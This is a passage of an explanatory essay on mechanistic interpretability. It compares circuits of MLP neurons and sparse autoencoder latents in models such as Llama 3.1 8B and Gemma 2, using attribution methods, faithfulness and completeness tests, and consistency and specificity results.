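More recently, researchers have looked for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Many believed that neurons were too hard to interpret, so they built circuits from sparse autoencoder latents or other learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that circuits of neurons can be just as small, and that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the wrong set of numbers.

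Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word's vector separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the MLP receives a vector x and computes

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

m = W_down h.

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors unit by unit. The vector h contains the MLP activations, one for each of the layer's 14,336 neurons. The vector m is the MLP output, which has 4,096 coordinates and is added to the residual stream. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, h has a privileged basis, unlike m.

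Earlier studies of circuits treated the coordinates of the MLP output m as neurons. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and output weights of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), so it adds (1, −1, 1, −1) to the output. A circuit of MLP activations needs one node for this contribution, while a circuit of output coordinates needs four. In Llama, a single neuron can affect all 4,096 output coordinates.

### Choosing neurons by their effect

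Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences that differ in the number of the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". The measure m is now the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one, here "have" minus "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to choose neurons and another 40 to test the circuit.

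Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's effect, or attribution. If v is the neuron's activation for the original sentence x and the altered sentence x′, the attribution is approximately

(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v.

If a neuron's activation is 2 for the plural and 0.5 for the singular, and its gradient is 0.4, its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that distinguishes singular from plural perfectly scores zero if nothing later in the model responds to it. A selectivity index would give that neuron a high score, because the index depends only on the difference in activation.

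Because the gradient can change as the activation changes, the integrated gradients method averages it over several steps between v(x′) and v(x). RelP instead freezes the model's nonlinear parts at the values they take for the sentence, so it needs only one gradient calculation. The freezing affects only the choice of neurons, and Arora and colleagues tested the chosen circuits in the original model.

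They used two tests. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit C works normally and every other node stays at its average activation. Completeness measures how much survives when the circuit itself is held at its averages and the rest of the model works normally:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with all the nodes held at their averages. Suppose m is 4 for M, 0 for ∅, 3.6 with only the circuit working and 0.4 with only the rest working. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, although the name suggests that higher completeness is better.

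The second test detects the redundancy that weakened the early ablation experiments. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, because the other neuron still produces the answer when the circuit is held constant.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder latents. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the count treats the same neuron at two different words as two nodes, so the circuit used a tiny share of the possible nodes.

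In two Gemma 2 models from Google, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, circuits of activations were again far smaller than circuits of outputs and competitive with circuits of latents. The comparison did not disadvantage the latents, because their circuits could include the part of the activation vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. But the sentences follow simple templates and the task has only two answers. Behaviour that depends on more kinds of information could require much larger circuits.

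A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to interpret. In a circuit for sentences like the one about secretaries, the neuron with the highest attribution at the subject noun has an automatically generated description that mentions the Portuguese word "podem", a plural form of "can". When Arora and colleagues inspected the text that affected this neuron most, they found its activation was negative for plural subjects in English and positive, though less clearly so, for plural forms of the same verb in Spanish and Portuguese. The neuron is related to grammatical number, but a researcher looking for units that respond only to English plural nouns might have overlooked it.

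The number of connections is a larger problem. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, too many for anyone to follow by hand, to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group and describe neurons.

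### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues' main example of an interpretable circuit answers two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had studied this task in 2025 using learned features in a different model, and found separate features for the intermediate step, "Texas". Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B showed the same steps.

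For the question about Dallas, they kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5 per cent of the total score of the model's five most likely next words, apart from 12 they excluded by hand. This left 257. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories Lindsey and colleagues found.

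They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's most likely answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. This is good evidence that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step toward answering "Austin" and that a few neurons can control this step.

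This result is weaker evidence that the circuit as a whole is interpretable. The 23 neurons are 9 per cent of the 257, and the researchers selected them because their descriptions made sense. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words that end in "un". The researchers chose the factor for each group separately, so each group had many chances to produce a fitting change.

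A test of one neuron on all 50 questions avoids some of these problems. The neuron with the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group is in layer 23, and its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. For most of the questions, they could switch the model's most likely answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

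These changes are much smaller than the one Templeton and colleagues made by holding the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum, so the result is better evidence of what the neuron does in normal use. It also shows that one neuron out of about 459,000 can matter a great deal for a particular task. The early ablation experiments could easily have missed such a neuron, because they ranked units by selectivity for a class and measured performance averaged over all classes.

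### How far the same neurons recur

A circuit found for one question may not describe how the model handles another. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore tested two further properties. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same units recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms its own task more than others. They examined five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

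For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 per cent of units with the highest attributions. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the examples. They did this with single neurons and again with much larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks), and computed the attributions with both a version of integrated gradients (IG) and RelP.

| | Components, IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, IG | Neurons, RelP |
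|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap in accuracy (mean) | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Li and Subramani measured the accuracy lost when they set a circuit to zero and subtracted the loss from zeroing a random set of the same size. Necessity is this difference as a share of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when they removed its own circuit, minus the average drop when they removed the circuits of the other five tasks. They reached the same conclusions using average activations instead of zeros.

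The larger components recur from example to example, but removing one task's circuit does about as much harm to other tasks as to its own. The circuits of neurons are specific to their task, but they contain only about 4 per cent of the neurons selected for a typical example.

That figure makes neurons seem to recur less often than they do, because the selections were so large. Ten per cent of the 239,616 neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000, more than 100 times as many as in Arora and colleagues' circuits for subject-verb agreement. The task circuits in this model averaged 2,242 neurons. If the selections were random, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples, so a common set of neurons does exist. Removing it does considerable harm, but most of the neurons selected for an example lie outside it.

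Part of the inconsistency may arise because different examples of the same task need different neurons. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", where the answer is "Frodo". Other sentences use other names, and neurons that represent Frodo don't help complete them. Similarly, the "Texas" neurons should matter for questions about Dallas and Houston but not for one about Chicago, while the "say a capital" neuron should matter for all of them. If so, a single fixed set of neurons doesn't correctly describe how the model performs the task. Li and Subramani suggest that researchers might treat a circuit as a set that varies with the input.

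It is harder to explain in this way another of their results, the small overlap between neuron circuits found with integrated gradients and with RelP. For the same model and task, the average overlap was only 0.16, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 1,000 neurons each with this overlap would share about 276. The inputs were the same, so most of the difference must come from the method. Choosing neurons by estimated effect is therefore better than choosing them by selectivity alone, but whether a neuron is included in a circuit can still depend on how researchers estimate the effect.

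### The same test with latents

Li and Subramani also repeated their experiments on Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons. The circuits of latents were about as specific as those of neurons, with an average gap of 28.3 per cent of normal accuracy compared with 29.7 per cent. The latent circuits were somewhat more consistent. On average, 17.3 per cent of the latents selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9.4 per cent of the neurons. Most of this difference came from addition, where the figures were 41 per cent for latents and 4 per cent for neurons. A larger autoencoder, tried on three of the tasks, did not make the circuits more consistent.

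For the sentences with two names, removing the 256 latents in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing the latents selected for each sentence cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentences' template and that the latents that select the name vary from sentence to sentence. The inconsistency appears with latents as well as neurons, which supports the view that some of it comes from the task.

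The latents' clearest advantage was that their circuits were smaller, with 226 units on average, about a tenth as many as the neuron circuits. Removing either kind of circuit did similar damage. Researchers who prefer learned features can cite this as a partial answer to Arora and colleagues, who had found that circuits of neurons and latents were about equally small.

However, the selection rule favoured small circuits of latents. Most latents are inactive for any given input, and Li and Subramani took 10 per cent of only the latents with a nonzero attribution, of which there were about 1,100 to 3,100 per example. For neurons, they took 10 per cent of all 24,000 or so. A fairer comparison would fix the number of units and measure the damage from removing them, because a circuit with the 226 most important neurons might do nearly as much as the one with 2,242. The experiment also put the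 latents at a disadvantage, because removing them left in place the part of the activations that the autoencoders could not reconstruct, which was between 6 and 53 per cent of the variance, depending on the layer.

Defenders of learned features can also reply that size was never their main argument. Templeton and colleagues found typical latents easier to interpret than typical neurons, and neither faithfulness nor completeness measures this. Arora and colleagues answer that researchers should first explain as much as they can with neurons, because learned features leave part of the model's activity unexplained and can split or absorb one another. They also point out that the researchers who introduced the kind of features Lindsey and colleagues used compared them with neurons chosen by an activation threshold, not by estimated effect. They want researchers to compare every new method of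 this kind with neurons. To determine which units explain more, such a comparison would also have to rate how well people can interpret the units with the largest effects in each circuit, since most units in random samples of neurons and latents play no part in the behaviour.
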